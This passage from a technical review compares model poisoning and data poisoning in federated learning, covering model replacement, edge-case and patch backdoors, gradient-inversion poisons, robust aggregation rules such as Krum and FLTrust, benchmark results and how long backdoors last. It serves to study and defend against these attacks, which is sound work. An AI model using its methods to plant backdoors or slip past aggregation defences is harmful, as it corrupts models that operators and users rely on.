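The gap was wider in word prediction, where each client was a Reddit user and the attacker wanted the model to complete a certain sentence with a chosen word. The paper gives two versions of the result and doesn't explain the discrepancy. Its introduction says that model replacement needed 8 of 80,000 clients to reach 50% backdoor accuracy, while data poisoning needed 400, or 50 times as many. The results section gives the shares as 0.01% and 2.5%, which are about 8 and 2,000 clients, so data poisoning needed 250 times as many.

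Model replacement needs so few malicious clients because they have to take part only rarely. The server selected 100 clients per round, so with eight malicious clients, it would pick one about once in 100 rounds. With 2,000, it would pick two or three every round.

*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) also found that data poisoning had limited success, in this case against aggregation rules designed to resist malicious clients. In this literature, "Byzantine" usually describes a participant that may send anything.

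### When data can do the same as a gradient

These experiments compare particular attacks, so they can't show that data poisoning is inherently weaker. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proved that data poisoning is no weaker in one setting.

The setting is personalised federated learning, in which each client keeps its own model and also helps train a global one. Training minimises the sum over all clients of two terms: the loss of the client's own model on its data, and a penalty that grows with the distance between that model and the global model. In each round, a client sends the gradient of its penalty, which shows the server which way that client would pull the global model.

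A data poisoner in this setting invents a dataset and otherwise follows the rules. A gradient attacker sends invented gradients. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- Every client's loss is convex, meaning that it has no separate valleys in which training could get stuck.
- The learning rate is constant.
- The penalty is the distance between the two models, its square, or a smoothed version of the distance.
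- A client that supplies enough honest data will get a personal model as close as it likes to the one it prefers, whatever data the others supply. Farhadkhani and colleagues call this local PAC* learning.

Under these conditions, a gradient attack that settles over time can bring the global model to any given set of weights if and only if an attacker can bring the model as close as they like to those weights by choosing the right dataset.

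The proof has two steps. First, if the attacker's gradients settle at a fixed value, some fixed personal model would produce nearly the same gradient. Second, the attacker can label many examples with that model. By the last assumption, honest training on those examples recovers the model, so the client ends up sending the gradient the attacker wanted.

With the squared penalty, the global model is the average of the personal models. Suppose each model has a single weight, ten honest clients have enough data to keep theirs at 0, and an eleventh client wants the global weight to be 1. Its personal weight must be 11, because (10 × 0 + 11) / 11 = 1. If the task is to predict a number y from a number x, the client can reach that weight by training on many examples in which y = 11x. The exaggerated labels have the same effect as the scaled-up update in model replacement.

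Exaggerated data can also be conspicuous. For linear regression, Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that a single poisoned example can move the global model to any target. But the example's input must grow in proportion to the number of users, N, and its label in proportion to N², so a basic check for outliers could catch it. The attacker can instead use examples of ordinary size, but their number must grow in proportion to N². In federated learning, the server wouldn't see either kind of example.

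The unsquared penalty limits how much any client can influence the model. In a test on handwritten digits, one attacker faced ten honest clients with 6,000 images each and tried to make the model read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. The attack succeeded with the squared penalty but failed with the unsquared one.

### Limits of the theorem

The theorem guarantees that a suitable dataset exists, but finding it takes information that an outsider may not have. In the example, the attacker could choose 11 only by knowing that the other ten clients' weights were at 0. In Farhadkhani and colleagues' practical attack, the attacker gets this kind of information by comparing two successive versions of the global model. The attacker works out the total gradient that moved the model from one version to the next, then subtracts its own contribution. This leaves the other clients' combined gradient,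 which the attacker can counteract. Someone who plants text on the web before training begins can't make that calculation.

The theorem also doesn't limit how much data the attacker supplies. Lu, Kamath and Yu found that in ordinary data poisoning, an attacker can reach some target weights only if the poison rate exceeds a threshold.

The theorem doesn't cover most deep networks. Their losses aren't convex, and swapping two neurons changes the weights without changing what the network computes, so a client has no single best set of weights. Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that the result essentially still applies when every layer but the last is frozen, as in head-only fine-tuning. The attacker must then be able to make an input with any chosen features, which is close to what feature collision attacks try to do. The theorem also concerns the model that training eventually converges to,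 so it doesn't cover a backdoor that one client plants in a single round and that later fades.

### Aggregation rules that resist attackers

The 2022 result does not show what happens when the server uses an aggregation rule that limits or discards suspicious updates. Two later papers address this question, and their answers seem to conflict.

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, proved that with the best methods, the unavoidable error in fitting the honest clients' data grows at the same rate for both kinds of attacker. This error is proportional to the share of malicious clients and to how much honest clients' gradients differ from one another. The proof covers a class of well-behaved losses that includes some non-convex ones.

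Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, looked instead at how much worse the model does on new data than on its training data. They measured this through stability, which is how much the trained model can change when one honest example changes. With f malicious clients out of n, the extra instability is proportional to

f / (n − f) for data poisoning

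and, when at least a third of the clients are malicious, it is at least proportional to

√( f / (n − 2f) ) for arbitrary updates.

If five of 15 clients are malicious, these expressions are 0.5 and 1. If seven are malicious, they are about 0.9 and 2.6. Manipulated updates can therefore do more damage than the best-designed data poisoning.

Boudou and colleagues give two reasons why a malicious participant can do more than a data poisoner. First, the loss function in their setting limits the gradient that any example can produce, so updates computed from data can't be arbitrarily large. Second, a data poisoner has to choose the dataset before training starts, and so can't react to messages sent during training. The malicious clients in their proof watch all the messages between honest clients and the server, and completely change their behaviour if a single honest example changes.

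The proof applies to convex losses and one aggregation rule, and it requires far more malicious clients than a large network of phones is likely to have. In simulations, arbitrary updates also did more harm than poisoned data when fewer than a third of the clients were malicious, but Boudou and colleagues couldn't establish whether that gap is fundamental or a constant factor. Their attacker also sees much more than a real client would. In *XFED*, for example, the attacker sees only its own data, its training code and the successive global models, and doesn't know the aggregation rule or other clients' updates.

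The best aggregation rule can also depend on the type of attacker. According to *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024), rules designed to resist malicious clients don't always beat plain averaging when attackers can only change labels and the clients' data differ enough.

### Turning a malicious gradient into images

Comparisons of model poisoning and data poisoning usually let the model poisoner both send arbitrary updates and adapt them during training. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi, 2025) separated these two advantages by letting the data poisoner adapt too.

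They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 and let the attacker add new poisons to every batch. At each step, the attacker works out a harmful gradient, then repeatedly adjusts the pixels of some starting images until the gradient they produce is as close as possible to the harmful one. This reverses the usual calculation, which computes a gradient from given images. Other researchers had developed the technique to reconstruct people's private training images from the gradients their devices send.

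To do this, the attacker must see the model's current weights at every step, know how the training program combines gradients and updates the weights, and have images similar to the training data. The attacker doesn't need to see the clean examples in the batch.

There may be no image that produces the desired gradient. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 adjustable values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), while a network usually has many more weights. Unlike a malicious client, a data poisoner may therefore have to settle for an approximation.

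Bouaziz and colleagues tried three harmful gradients. One reverses the direction of training, another moves the model at right angles to the useful direction so that it makes no progress, and the third is a version of ALIE. They also compared plain gradient steps with Adam, a common method that rescales each step. The table shows the best accuracy reached during training when 1% of the contributions were malicious. Random guessing would score 10%.

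| Harmful gradient | Sent directly, plain steps | Imitated with images, plain steps | Sent directly, Adam | Imitated with images, Adam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reversed | 10.1% | Training slightly slower at most | 10.0% | 66.4% |
| At right angles | 10.2% | Training slightly slower at most | 9.9% | 66.4% |
| ALIE | 10.2% | Training collapsed in 3 of 4 runs | 10.2% | 66.3% |

Without an attack, the model trained with Adam reached 67.1%, so the images barely affected its accuracy. Raising the poison rate to 20% lowered it to between 61.2% and 62.5%, and the model took 17 to 34 passes through the data to get there instead of four. Adam limits the size of each step, which makes it harder for training to collapse suddenly.

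Poisoned data can therefore sometimes do as much damage as a manipulated gradient, but less reliably. The collapses with 1% poisoned data are still notable, because the noise attack described earlier had to alter every training image.

The ALIE images also got past Multi-Krum, an aggregation rule that defends against poisoning by keeping the gradients closest to one another. Bouaziz and colleagues set the rule to tolerate 10% malicious contributions, but with 5% poison it accepted 91% of the poisoned gradients, and the model's accuracy fell drastically. The attack became weaker when the images had to have valid pixel values, and weaker still when they had to resemble real photographs.

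Bouaziz and colleagues call their setup "an impractical threat model for now" because ordinary data poisoners get one chance to act and can't see the model's weights. A malicious client in federated learning comes closer to having the access that setup assumes. It receives the current weights whenever the server selects it, and it can change its data between rounds. But it isn't selected in every round, and it usually trains for many steps before returning an update.

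### What separates the two attackers

The ability to send arbitrary updates matters most to an attacker who will be selected only once. None of these results shows that a single client could replace a neural network in one round by changing only its data. But model replacement works best when the server accepts an update about a hundred times the normal size, and a cap on update size removes much of that advantage.

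A malicious client has other advantages that a cap doesn't affect. Because it receives the current model, it can design poisons for that model instead of guessing. Such knowledge made a large difference in the image experiments described earlier. The client can also check whether a backdoor still works and renew it the next time the server selects that client. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that federated models may keep learning after deployment, so the attacker may get many more chances. A pretraining attacker can't renew a backdoor in a model whose training has ended.

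The server also can't inspect the client's data, so the client's poisoned examples don't need labels that look correct, as Goldblum and colleagues note.

Some attacks work without repeated access or the victim's weights, as the poisoned images that Geiping and colleagues made by gradient matching did. Repeated access seems to matter more for destroying a model's accuracy, where the attacker has to keep counteracting the clean data, and for maintaining a backdoor that honest clients' updates would otherwise erase.

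A client could use most of these advantages without sending a manipulated update. It could run the official training software and choose new poisons each time it received the model. Federated experiments in which the attacker poisons a dataset once, before training, may therefore underestimate what a malicious client can do with data alone.

To prevent this, the server would have to stop clients from changing either their data or their updates. Boudou and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that would let a client show that its updates come from a dataset it committed to at the start, without revealing the data. This would rule out model replacement and switching to new poisons during training. However, a client could still commit to a poisoned dataset, which the server would be unable to read.

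## How well do federated attacks work under realistic conditions?

Many experiments on federated poisoning give the attacker a fifth or more of the clients, or let malicious clients join whenever they like. When researchers drop those assumptions, untargeted attacks do much less damage, and a simple cap on the size of each update prevents most of the remaining damage. Backdoors are harder to stop, because although a cap defeats model replacement, which relies on a single oversized update, it often fails against a backdoor that several clients build up over many rounds. After those clients leave, some backdoors fade within a few rounds, but the longest-lasting one reported survived for more than a thousand.

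### Lowering accuracy with very few clients

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested untargeted attacks with 0.1% of clients malicious for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, the shares they consider realistic for networks of phones. They simulated federations of 1,000 clients for CIFAR-10, 34,000 for FEMNIST (handwritten characters grouped by writer) and 5,000 for Purchase (shopping records to sort into 100 classes). Each round, the server selected 50 clients for FEMNIST and 25 for each of the other two.

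The data poisoners gave their examples wrong labels, chosen by a fixed rule or by taking the label to which a stand-in model gave the lowest probability. The model poisoners trained the global model to do worse on ordinary data, then multiplied the resulting update by a very large factor. The table shows the global model's accuracy under plain averaging.

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning by 0.01% of clients |
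| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Earlier papers had argued that a single malicious client could keep plain averaging from ever producing a working model, so these losses are surprisingly small. They are small mainly because each round uses a random selection of clients. With 50 clients selected per round, an attacker who controls 0.01% of all clients takes part in about one round in 200, or two or three of the 500 rounds in the FEMNIST run.

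The FEMNIST figures above come from the paper's introduction. Its detailed results instead show a loss of about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 points for model poisoning, which reverses the order of the two attacks.

The accuracy figures for model poisoning are also too favorable, because Shejwalkar and colleagues report the highest accuracy the model reaches at any point in training. Under plain averaging, one enormous update ruins the model and, they note, prevents any further learning. The 73.4% may therefore be the model's accuracy before the server first selected a malicious client, in which case the finished model was useless. An operator could restore a saved copy but would also have to keep the malicious clients out. Selecting more clients per round increases the danger. Some production systems select up to 5,000 at a time, and if 0.01% of all clients were malicious, about 39%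 of rounds that size would include at least one.

The data-poisoning figures, by contrast, come from tests that favoured the attacker. Each malicious client trained on 20,000 to 50,000 mislabelled examples, while a typical honest client had about 20 examples on FEMNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 100 times the honest average a realistic maximum. With that much data per malicious client, accuracy losses on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 were negligible even when 1% of clients were malicious. They suggest the server limit how much data each client may use. The official training software could enforce the limit, since a data poisoner doesn't tamper with it.

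### Rules that limit or discard updates

Robust aggregation replaces plain averaging with a rule that a few bad updates can't easily sway. Norm bounding, described earlier, caps the size of each update. Trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest proposed changes to each weight and averages the rest. Krum keeps only one client's update, the one with the smallest total squared distance to its nearest neighbours. Multi-Krum averages several updates chosen this way.

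Suppose four honest clients propose changing a weight by 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, and a malicious one proposes 50. Plain averaging gives 10.4. Norm bounding with a cap of 1 gives 0.6, trimmed mean gives 0.53 and Krum gives 0.5. If the malicious client proposes 0.9 instead, it stays under the cap, and norm bounding gives 0.58, compared with 0.5 for the honest clients alone. The attacker gains little in that round but can try again whenever the server selects it.

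These small gains don't add up to much in untargeted attacks. In most of Shejwalkar and colleagues' settings, attacks by 1% of clients reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point when the server used norm bounding, Multi-Krum or trimmed mean. In another of their experiments, 0.1% of clients ran the strongest model-poisoning attacks for 5,000 rounds. Accuracy didn't fall with Multi-Krum or trimmed mean, and it fell by less than 5 percentage points with norm bounding.

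Norm bounding also takes much less computation than Multi-Krum, which compares every pair of updates, or about 12.5 million pairs when the server selects 5,000 clients. Krum also reduces accuracy when clients' data differ. On CIFAR-10 with no attacker, it cut accuracy from 86.6% to 46.9%, probably because a single client's update represents the others badly. Norm bounding and trimmed mean did not reduce accuracy in the same test.

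Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated a federation of 50 organisations that all take part in every round, each training on data from many users. Some of those users supplied poisoned data. Accuracy hardly changed, even under plain averaging, whether the malicious users were spread across all the organisations or concentrated in a few. This result depends on honest organisations greatly outnumbering poisoned ones, and in a federation of five hospitals, one poisoned hospital would be a fifth of the total. The researchers didn't test model poisoning by organisations.

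None of these results covers backdoors. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that simple label flipping barely affects general accuracy but can plant a backdoor even when the server uses strong defences. The same contrast appeared in pretraining.

### The dispute over capping updates

In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), Sun, Kairouz and colleagues found that norm bounding and a little random noise largely stopped backdoors without hurting the model's ordinary performance. The attack they tested was a form of model replacement.

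Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues replied in *Attack of the Tails* (2020) with attacks they called edge-case backdoors. As Zhang, Liu and colleagues explain in *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of federated attacks and defences, the attacker chooses inputs that are unlikely to appear in anyone's ordinary data and trains the model to misclassify them. For a model that reads modern handwritten digits, the attacker might use digits from old Swedish records. Honest clients have few such images, so their updates do little to correct the error. The attacker also keeps the malicious update within the size cap, so the cap has no effect on it.

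*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of attack in a common setup. The experiments started from models that had already finished ordinary training, and the attacker controlled 10% of the clients. Each round, the server randomly selected 10 of 100 clients for CIFAR-10 and 30 of 3,550 for FEMNIST. For 300 rounds, each selected malicious client trained on batches in which 20 of the 64 examples were poisons. In a separate test, all the malicious clients took part in one round and scaled up their updates, as in model replacement.

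The table shows the average attack success rate over 30 rounds. In the many-round attacks, these were the last 30 rounds before the attacker stopped.

| Aggregation rule | One round, patch trigger, CIFAR-10 | Many rounds, patch trigger, CIFAR-10 | Many rounds, patch trigger, FEMNIST | Many rounds, rare inputs, FEMNIST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain averaging | 99.4% | 58.2% | 65.2% | 91.6% |
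| Norm bounding | 0.0% | 48.9% | 66.9% | 93.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8% | 82.6% | 85.6% | 93.0% |
| Krum | 75.8% | 5.1% | 0.2% | 96.5% |

Norm bounding completely stopped the one-round attack but made little difference to attacks spread over many rounds. Both sides of the dispute were therefore right about the attacks they tested. These results also go further than *Attack of the Tails*, because an ordinary patch got past norm bounding without rare inputs.

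Krum had nearly the opposite weakness. It blocked the slow patch attack on both datasets but usually failed to stop the one-round attack on CIFAR-10. That attack got through because Krum selects updates with close neighbours, and the scaled-up updates were close to one another, though far from the honest ones. Attacks using rare inputs also got past it on FEMNIST.

The figures are higher for trimmed mean than for plain averaging, but this doesn't necessarily mean that trimming helps an attacker. Dao and colleagues set the server's learning rate to 0.1 for every defence that uses one, and in another test a low rate made a backdoor take hold more slowly. If plain averaging ran at 0.1 and trimmed mean at a higher rate, that difference alone could explain the gap.

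The attacker's share of clients is the least realistic part of the setup. If the attacker controls 10% of clients and ten are selected per round, the attacker contributes one update per round on average. At 0.1%, that would fall to about one update every hundred rounds, giving honest updates much more time to gradually undo each small gain. The many-round results are therefore strong evidence about a federation in which one client in ten is malicious, but much weaker evidence about Gboard.

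### Claims that failed under common conditions

Researchers who introduce an attack usually choose the settings in which they test it. Zhang and colleagues tested 15 attacks against 17 defences, for a total of 2,040 combinations of attack, defence and setting. They used two datasets, CIFAR-10 and MNIST (handwritten digits), distributed the data among clients both evenly and unevenly, and had clients report after either one step of local training or several. All clients took part in every round, which is more realistic for a federation of institutions than for one of phones.

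Simple attacks often beat sophisticated ones. The table gives the average success rate of five backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 across all the defences.

| Attack | What the malicious clients do | Average ASR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | Train on images with a fixed patch | 74.2% |
| Distributed backdoor | Each train on a different piece of the patch | 63.3% |
| Model replacement | Scale up a backdoored update | 57.3% |
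| Edge-case backdoor | Train on rare inputs with wrong labels | 40.5% |
| Neurotoxin | Put the backdoor in weights that honest clients rarely change | 25.5% |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the simpler attacks succeed because they have few settings to adjust. More elaborate attacks need tuning for each dataset and training procedure, so a shared benchmark may understate what an attacker could achieve with time to experiment.

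Untargeted attacks followed the same pattern. Without an attack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged 71.2% across the defences. Clients that sent random noise cut it to 50.3%. Updates designed to get past particular aggregation rules cut it to 50.5%, and in a timing test on MNIST that attack took 97 times as long as normal training. ALIE, the attack that relies on small, plausible changes, only lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 70.1%, but on MNIST it cut accuracy from 95.1% to 57.6%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the small effect on CIFAR-10 to ALIE's formula for sizing its changes, which gave values too small to do much damage there.

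The number of steps clients trained for before reporting also mattered. Model-poisoning attacks did more damage when clients reported after every step, while most backdoors worked better when clients trained for several steps first. Real systems generally use several steps to reduce communication, so their setup favours backdoors.

The distributed backdoor, which splits a trigger among several malicious clients, did much worse in Dao and colleagues' tests. The paper that introduced it had reported that splitting the trigger works better than giving each of them the whole one, but Dao and colleagues found the reverse when clients were selected at random. The split trigger reached 37.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 58.2% for a whole trigger of the same size, and 0.2% on FEMNIST, compared with 65.2%. In the original experiments, all the malicious clients took part in the same rounds. When Dao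 and colleagues restored that condition, the attack became stronger and longer-lasting.

They also found mistakes in published code. A3FL, an attack that adjusts its trigger to suit the current model, allowed pixel values that no real image could have. It became much less effective once they corrected this. The code for Neurotoxin trained and tested the backdoor on the same data.

Some defences also failed. FLAME groups updates by direction, discards the outliers, then clips the remaining updates and adds noise. Zhang and colleagues found that it cut the average success rate of data-poisoning attacks on CIFAR-10 from 57.9% to 17.9%. Against Dao and colleagues' patch attack on the same dataset, it caught only 11.5% of the malicious updates and left the success rate at 84.2%. The two benchmarks differed in which clients took part in each round and in whether the model had already finished training.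 We can't tell from either benchmark which difference was responsible for the gap in results.

Multi-Krum did well in both benchmarks. It held the average attack success rate to 8.6% in Zhang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 and the patch attack's to 12.2% in Dao and colleagues'. But it requires an estimate of how many updates are malicious. Dao and colleagues used the exact number for each round, which a real server would have to guess. Even with the exact number, Multi-Krum failed against IBA, which also optimises its trigger. It discarded about 82% of the malicious updates, but the backdoor's success rate stayed at 100%.

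The defences weakened further when clients' data differed. With such data, only FLTrust, which relies on a small clean dataset held by the server, kept average accuracy near 80% under untargeted attacks. The next best defences kept it at about 66%. Data varies widely from one phone or hospital to the next, so results from evenly divided datasets probably overstate the protection a real federation would get.

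### Random selection, slow devices and lost connections

Chen and colleagues' 2026 benchmark adds more of the conditions that phones face. The server picks 10 of 100 clients at random, clients hold different mixtures of data, slow devices train for less time, and some updates go missing because of poor connections. Between 1% and 10% of clients are malicious, and they are not allowed to scale up their updates. The server uses plain averaging with no defence.

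Chen and colleagues tested six backdoor attacks on image, text and tabular data, both in this setting and in an idealised one. In the idealised setting, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many datasets. Under the practical conditions, the results varied much more. On Texas100, a tabular dataset, the edge-case attack still worked consistently, but the distributed backdoor, model replacement and Neurotoxin attacks succeeded much less often. On CIFAR-10 and two text datasets, several attacks remained highly successful.

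Adding malicious clients didn't always help the attacker. On Purchase100, another tabular dataset, the distributed backdoor had a high success rate at one share of malicious clients, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same point, which an operator would notice. Success rates also varied widely from round to round, so measuring only the last round could make an unreliable attack look strong. Chen and colleagues therefore averaged over the last 10% of rounds and reported how much the results varied.

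The practical setting changed several conditions at once, so the comparison doesn't show whether uneven data, slow devices or lost connections weakened the attacks most. Model replacement was at a further disadvantage because attackers weren't allowed to scale their updates. The benchmark shows that results from ideal conditions don't transfer reliably to practical ones, but that some backdoors still work against an undefended federation when at most 10% of its clients are malicious.

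### Why backdoors fade, and what makes them last

After malicious clients stop taking part, honest clients keep training the model on data without the trigger, and their updates change some of the weights that the backdoor uses. Dao and colleagues explain that a backdoor with a fixed patch relies on a memorised link between that patch and one class. Training on normal images strengthens the connection between each class and its natural features, which gradually weakens the memorised link.

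They measured a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds after the attack for which its success rate stayed above 50%, and followed each model for 300 rounds. Under plain averaging, the patch backdoor lasted 263 rounds on CIFAR-10 and 48 on FEMNIST. Under trimmed mean, it lasted only 20 rounds on CIFAR-10, although it had been stronger than under plain averaging when the attack ended.

A higher server learning rate gives each round's updates more weight, so malicious clients plant a backdoor sooner and honest clients remove it sooner. Dao and colleagues recommend a rate between 0.4 and 0.6 as a compromise. The best rate depends on whether malicious clients are likely to stay for a long time or only briefly.

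Backdoors that use rare inputs can last longer, since honest clients seldom train on anything similar. On FEMNIST, one lasted 198 rounds, about four times as long as the patch. On CIFAR-10, the recorded lifespan was zero, but this is weak evidence of how quickly the backdoor fades, because its success rate had peaked at 50.5% during the attack, barely above the 50% threshold.

*Neurotoxin* (2022) confines the backdoor to weights that honest clients seldom change much. In Kurita and colleagues' terms, this brings the backdoor's gradient closer to a right angle with the honest one, so ordinary training does less to undo the backdoor. *Chameleon* (2023) instead ties the trigger to the features of ordinary images, which honest clients' training tends to preserve.

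When Dao and colleagues retested both methods, Neurotoxin's benefit depended on whether all the malicious clients trained on the same data. When their data differed, each client running Neurotoxin picked a different set of weights. Together they spread the backdoor over more of the network, including weights that honest clients change, so it faded sooner. Dao and colleagues consider separate datasets more realistic. But an attacker who controls the software on several devices could send them all the same poisoned examples, so the condition that favours Neurotoxin is also plausible.

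Newer attacks also adapt the trigger to the model during training. In Dao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 with plain averaging, two of these attacks, A3FL and IBA, still had success rates above 50% when the 300 rounds ended. Part of that success doesn't come from poisoning, because an optimised trigger can exploit features that an unpoisoned model already associates with the target class. Dao and colleagues saw success rates of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before the malicious clients had begun to poison the model. If lifespan is measured as how long the success rate stays above 50%, such a trigger could have a long measured lifespan even if honest training had erased everything the attacker planted.

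*Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest-lasting backdoor. The attack keeps adjusting the trigger so that the model's response to a triggered image differs as much as possible from its response to the original. This is meant to separate the backdoor from the ordinary task, so that honest updates interfere with it less. The researchers trained a model on unevenly distributed CIFAR-10 data with FLAME as the defence, and removed all malicious clients after 400 rounds. The backdoor stayed effective for more than 1,000 rounds, although the paper doesn't make clear whether that count starts at the removal. Neurotoxin and an ordinary patch backdoor gradually lost effectiveness in the same test.

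Wang and colleagues argue that their trigger does more than exploit mistakes the model would make anyway. The most direct check would be to test the finished trigger on a model that had never been poisoned. Their durability test compares the attack only with other attacks, so it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the malicious clients' poisoning and how much the trigger could cause alone.

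The timing of an attack also matters. Dao and colleagues started their attacks after the model had finished ordinary training, when honest clients' updates tend to be small. A backdoor planted earlier would have to survive larger updates and more rounds. Targeted data poisoning should depend on timing even more. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020) studies malicious clients that mislabel the kind of example they want the model to misclassify. Honest clients may hold correctly labelled examples of the same kind, and every round of training on them directly counteracts the attack. These attackers would do best to act in the last rounds, when little honest training remains. A client can't choose when the server selects it, but it can send honest updates until the global model stops improving and then start poisoning.

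## What changes when federated learning starts from a pretrained model?

Many federations now start from a pretrained model, and their clients adjust only a small part of it. If they train just the last layer, the model can learn a trigger only through features that the frozen layers already compute. If they train LoRA matrices in a language model, the model learns backdoors easily once enough of the data is poisoned, even when every client is honest. Attackers can also act through the pretrained model or the server, without a malicious client. None of the papers discussed here repeated its attack on the same federation starting from random weights, so they don't show how much difference pretraining makes.

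### What the clients train

Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, describe the usual sequence, in which a developer takes a model pretrained on public data, fine-tunes it centrally on whatever suitable data is available, and then uses federated learning for data that can't leave its owners. This improves accuracy and reduces the amount of data clients send. In their image network, the last layer has 12,810 of the 970,762 weights, so a client that sends only that layer sends about 50 kilobytes per round instead of 3.7 megabytes.

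Clients that fine-tune a language model usually train LoRA matrices and send only those to the server, which averages them. In *FedGraph*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to cut the number of trainable weights in Llama-2-7B from 6.7 billion to 16.8 million. They expect such federations to have a few dozen to a few hundred institutions, because the training needs powerful hardware.

### A backdoor in the last layer

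Perifanis and Pavlidis wrote their experiments for a summer-school tutorial in October 2026. They took a small network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned all of it on 40,000 sketches in ten classes, reaching 97.5% accuracy. Ten simulated clients, each with a different mixture of sketches, then trained only the last layer for 50 rounds under plain averaging, with the other layers frozen. Every client took part in every round.

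In the backdoor attack, each malicious client added a small white patch to the corner of 20% of its sketches and labelled them as donuts. In the label-flipping attack, malicious clients relabelled all their circles as donuts without changing the images. The malicious clients otherwise followed the training rules, so both attacks are data poisoning. The first table shows the backdoor results, and the second shows the share of circles that the model classified as donuts after label flipping.

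| Malicious clients | Share of all training sketches with the patch | Backdoor ASR, plain averaging | Backdoor ASR, FLTrust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 6.8% | 21.9% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 10.0% | 31.3% | 4.0% |
| 100% | 20.0% | 54.7% | 50.2% |

| Malicious clients | Share of training circles relabelled | Circles called donuts, plain averaging | Circles called donuts, FLTrust |
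| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 64.3% | 12.6% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 21.4% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 100% | 100% | 97.8% | 97.8% |

The backdoor's success rate rose slowly and was still rising when training stopped. With half the clients malicious, it went from 27.3% to 31.3% over the last ten rounds. The backdoor lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary sketches by at most 0.8 percentage points, so an accuracy test would not have exposed it.

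In the label-flipping attack, three malicious clients did more damage than five. Perifanis and Pavlidis drew a new set of malicious clients for each setting, and the set of three happened to hold most of the circles. When the other layers are frozen, averaging produces roughly the same last layer as one developer would get by training it on everyone's data. The model then learns to call circles donuts only if most of the circles are labeled as donuts. The share of malicious clients can therefore be a poor guide to an attack's strength when clients hold different kinds of data.

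### Checking updates against clean data

FLTrust is an aggregation rule for a server that has a small set of clean examples. In this case, the server kept 1,000 sketches from the central fine-tuning. Each round, it trains its own copy of the last layer on them, which gives it a trusted update, Δ₀. It then scores the update Δₖ from client k by its direction:

sₖ = max(0, cos(Δₖ, Δ₀))

The cosine is 1 if the two updates point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The server scales every client's update to the length of Δ₀ and averages them, weighted by the scores.

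Suppose the last layer has two weights and the backdoor depends on the second. The trusted update is (1, 0), an honest client sends (2, 0) and a malicious client sends (3, 4). Plain averaging gives (2.5, 2). FLTrust rescales the clients' updates to (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), gives them scores of 1 and 0.6, and takes the score-weighted average, which is (0.85, 0.3). The second weight still moves towards the backdoor, but by 0.3 instead of 2.

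In the experiment, FLTrust never excluded a client completely. Most of each malicious client's data was clean, so its update was always somewhat similar to the trusted one. With 30% of clients malicious, their share of the average fell from 34.3% to 18.2%. The backdoor's success rate fell by a much larger proportion, from 21.9% to 1.8%, and Perifanis and Pavlidis attribute part of this to the rescaling. With half the clients malicious, the success rate was still rising slowly, from 3.0% to 4.0% over the last ten rounds. FLTrust gave little protection when all the clients were malicious, because there were no honest updates to favour.

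These results come from a small teaching exercise in which Perifanis and Pavlidis ran each setting once. The server's clean sketches came from the same collection as the test sketches, which favours the defence. The attackers also didn't enlarge their updates or try to imitate honest ones.

### Why a frozen network can be both easy and hard to poison

In the feature-collision experiments described earlier, one altered photograph was enough to fool a model with a frozen network. Here, 843 sketches with a patch produced a backdoor that worked about a fifth of the time. This is probably because the two attacks change the frozen features by very different amounts.

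The last layer scores an image for "donut" by multiplying its features, h, by a list of weights, w. Adding the patch shifts the features to h + δ, which changes the score by w · δ. For the backdoor to work, training has to make w · δ large without disturbing the scores of ordinary sketches. A gradient step on a patched sketch moves w in the direction of h + δ, and training on clean sketches cancels most of the movement along h. The remaining movement is roughly proportional to δ, so it raises w · δ in proportion to ‖δ‖². If a patch shifted the features a tenth as far, the backdoor would form about a hundred times more slowly under plain gradient steps. The clients in this experiment used Adam, which rescales each step and would reduce the difference.

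An attacker who uses feature collision avoids this problem by searching for pixel changes that strongly affect the features, whereas Perifanis and Pavlidis chose their patch without using the network. Feature collision also only has to change the model's answer for one image, while a patch has to work on thousands of sketches.

Perifanis and Pavlidis argue that freezing the early layers makes backdoors harder to plant than in training from scratch, where those layers could learn to detect the patch. This is an inference, because they didn't run that comparison or measure how much the patch changed the features. A malicious client receives the frozen layers with the rest of the model, so it could design a patch that they respond to strongly, as the latent-backdoor attackers did. The success rates in the table may therefore understate what a more careful attacker could achieve.

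### Honest clients with poisoned data

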